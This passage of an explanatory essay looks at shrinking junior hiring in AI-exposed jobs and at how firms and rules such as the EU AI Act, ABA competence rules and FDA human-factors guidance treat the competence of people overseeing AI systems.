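There are some signs that companies are hiring fewer junior workers. Using records from ADP, a large US payroll company, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2025 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Employment of software developers in that age group was almost 20% below its peak, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Hosseini and Lichtinger, at Harvard, found that US companies that adopted generative AI reduced their junior staff compared with companies that did not, mainly by hiring fewer people.

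Both studies fit the theory, but their results may also reflect the sharp rise in interest rates from 2022 and the fact that many software companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford economists adjusted for shocks that affected a whole company, but not for pressures that hit junior staff hardest. Neither study measured whether the juniors who still got jobs were learning less, which may matter as much as how many juniors there are.

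Not every company that makes and sells these tools favours cutting junior jobs. In August 2025 Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, called replacing junior staff with AI one of the dumbest ideas he had heard, because in ten years nobody would have learned anything. Rogelberg reports that Amazon nevertheless cut 16,000 jobs in January 2026. That figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how many junior engineers Amazon still trains.

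IBM announced in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. It had also rewritten the jobs so that, for example, new human resources staff step in when a chatbot falls short and correct its answers, and junior developers spend less time on routine code and more with customers. Correcting a chatbot is good practice for a future reviewer, provided that someone more experienced corrects the new employee's mistakes.

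Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman of Microsoft have proposed something closer to medical training, in which teaching juniors would be a formal part of a senior engineer's job. It is too early to know whether either approach produces better reviewers. Companies also have a reason to leave training to others, because a junior who takes five years to train can then leave for a competitor.

The World Economic Forum points out that experts with doctorates score about 65% on GPQA, a science test, while the best model's score rose from 39% in late 2023 to about 94% in 2026. If agents kept improving and reviewing were like answering exam questions, a shortage of human reviewers would hardly matter by the time it arrived. But many of the errors in the earlier cases came from a wrong method or a misunderstood goal, which such a test doesn't measure. A firm can't know in 2026 which kind of reviewing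 it will need in 2036. Since it can stop training juniors at any time but needs years to start again, it seems wise to keep training some.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has three articles on the competence of the people who use and oversee AI systems. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan.

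| | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: knowledge of AI among staff | Providers and deployers of any AI system | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since July 2026 |
| Article 14: systems that people can oversee | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 26: competent overseers | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates as Article 14 |

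As of December 2026, only Article 4 applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the later dates for the other two, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of these standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers how providers manage quality.

The same regulation weakened Article 4. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the two versions. Organisations previously had to do what they could to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to "support the development" of it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Bundesnetzagentur adds that they don't need standard courses or certificates, but recommends that they keep records of what they do.

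The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

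The European Commission's *Article 26* comes closest to a rule about expertise. It requires deployers to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but the Act does not define "necessary". An explanatory passage, ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, describes competence as "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority", which leaves out knowledge of the field. A recruiter could argue that interpreting a ranking of nurses correctly requires knowing what nurses do, but would have to infer that requirement from the general wording. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on deployers' duties among the Commission's plans for 2026, and that guidance could be more specific.

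A company can't avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that human involvement does not change whether a system counts as high-risk, and that creating an agent to sift CVs can itself bring heavier obligations.

Professional rules place more emphasis on knowledge of the field. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states follow closely, lawyers need the legal knowledge and skill reasonably necessary for each case. They can take on an unfamiliar kind of case if they study it or work with a lawyer who knows it. Under the association's 2024 opinion on generative AI, lawyers must also reasonably understand the tools they use, and how much they check should depend on the tool and the task. The bar exam, which lawyers usually take once at the start of their careers, tests general legal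 knowledge but not whether they can find the flaw in a contract that an agent has drafted.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors in medical devices comes closer to a test of supervision, although it tests the product and not the individual user. It recommends that manufacturers watch at least 15 people from each group of intended users carry out the tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm. A regulator could adapt this to agents by giving typical supervisors work containing deliberate errors and counting how many they catch. The regulator would still have to set a minimum catch rate, and neither the AI Act nor the lawyers' rules provide one.
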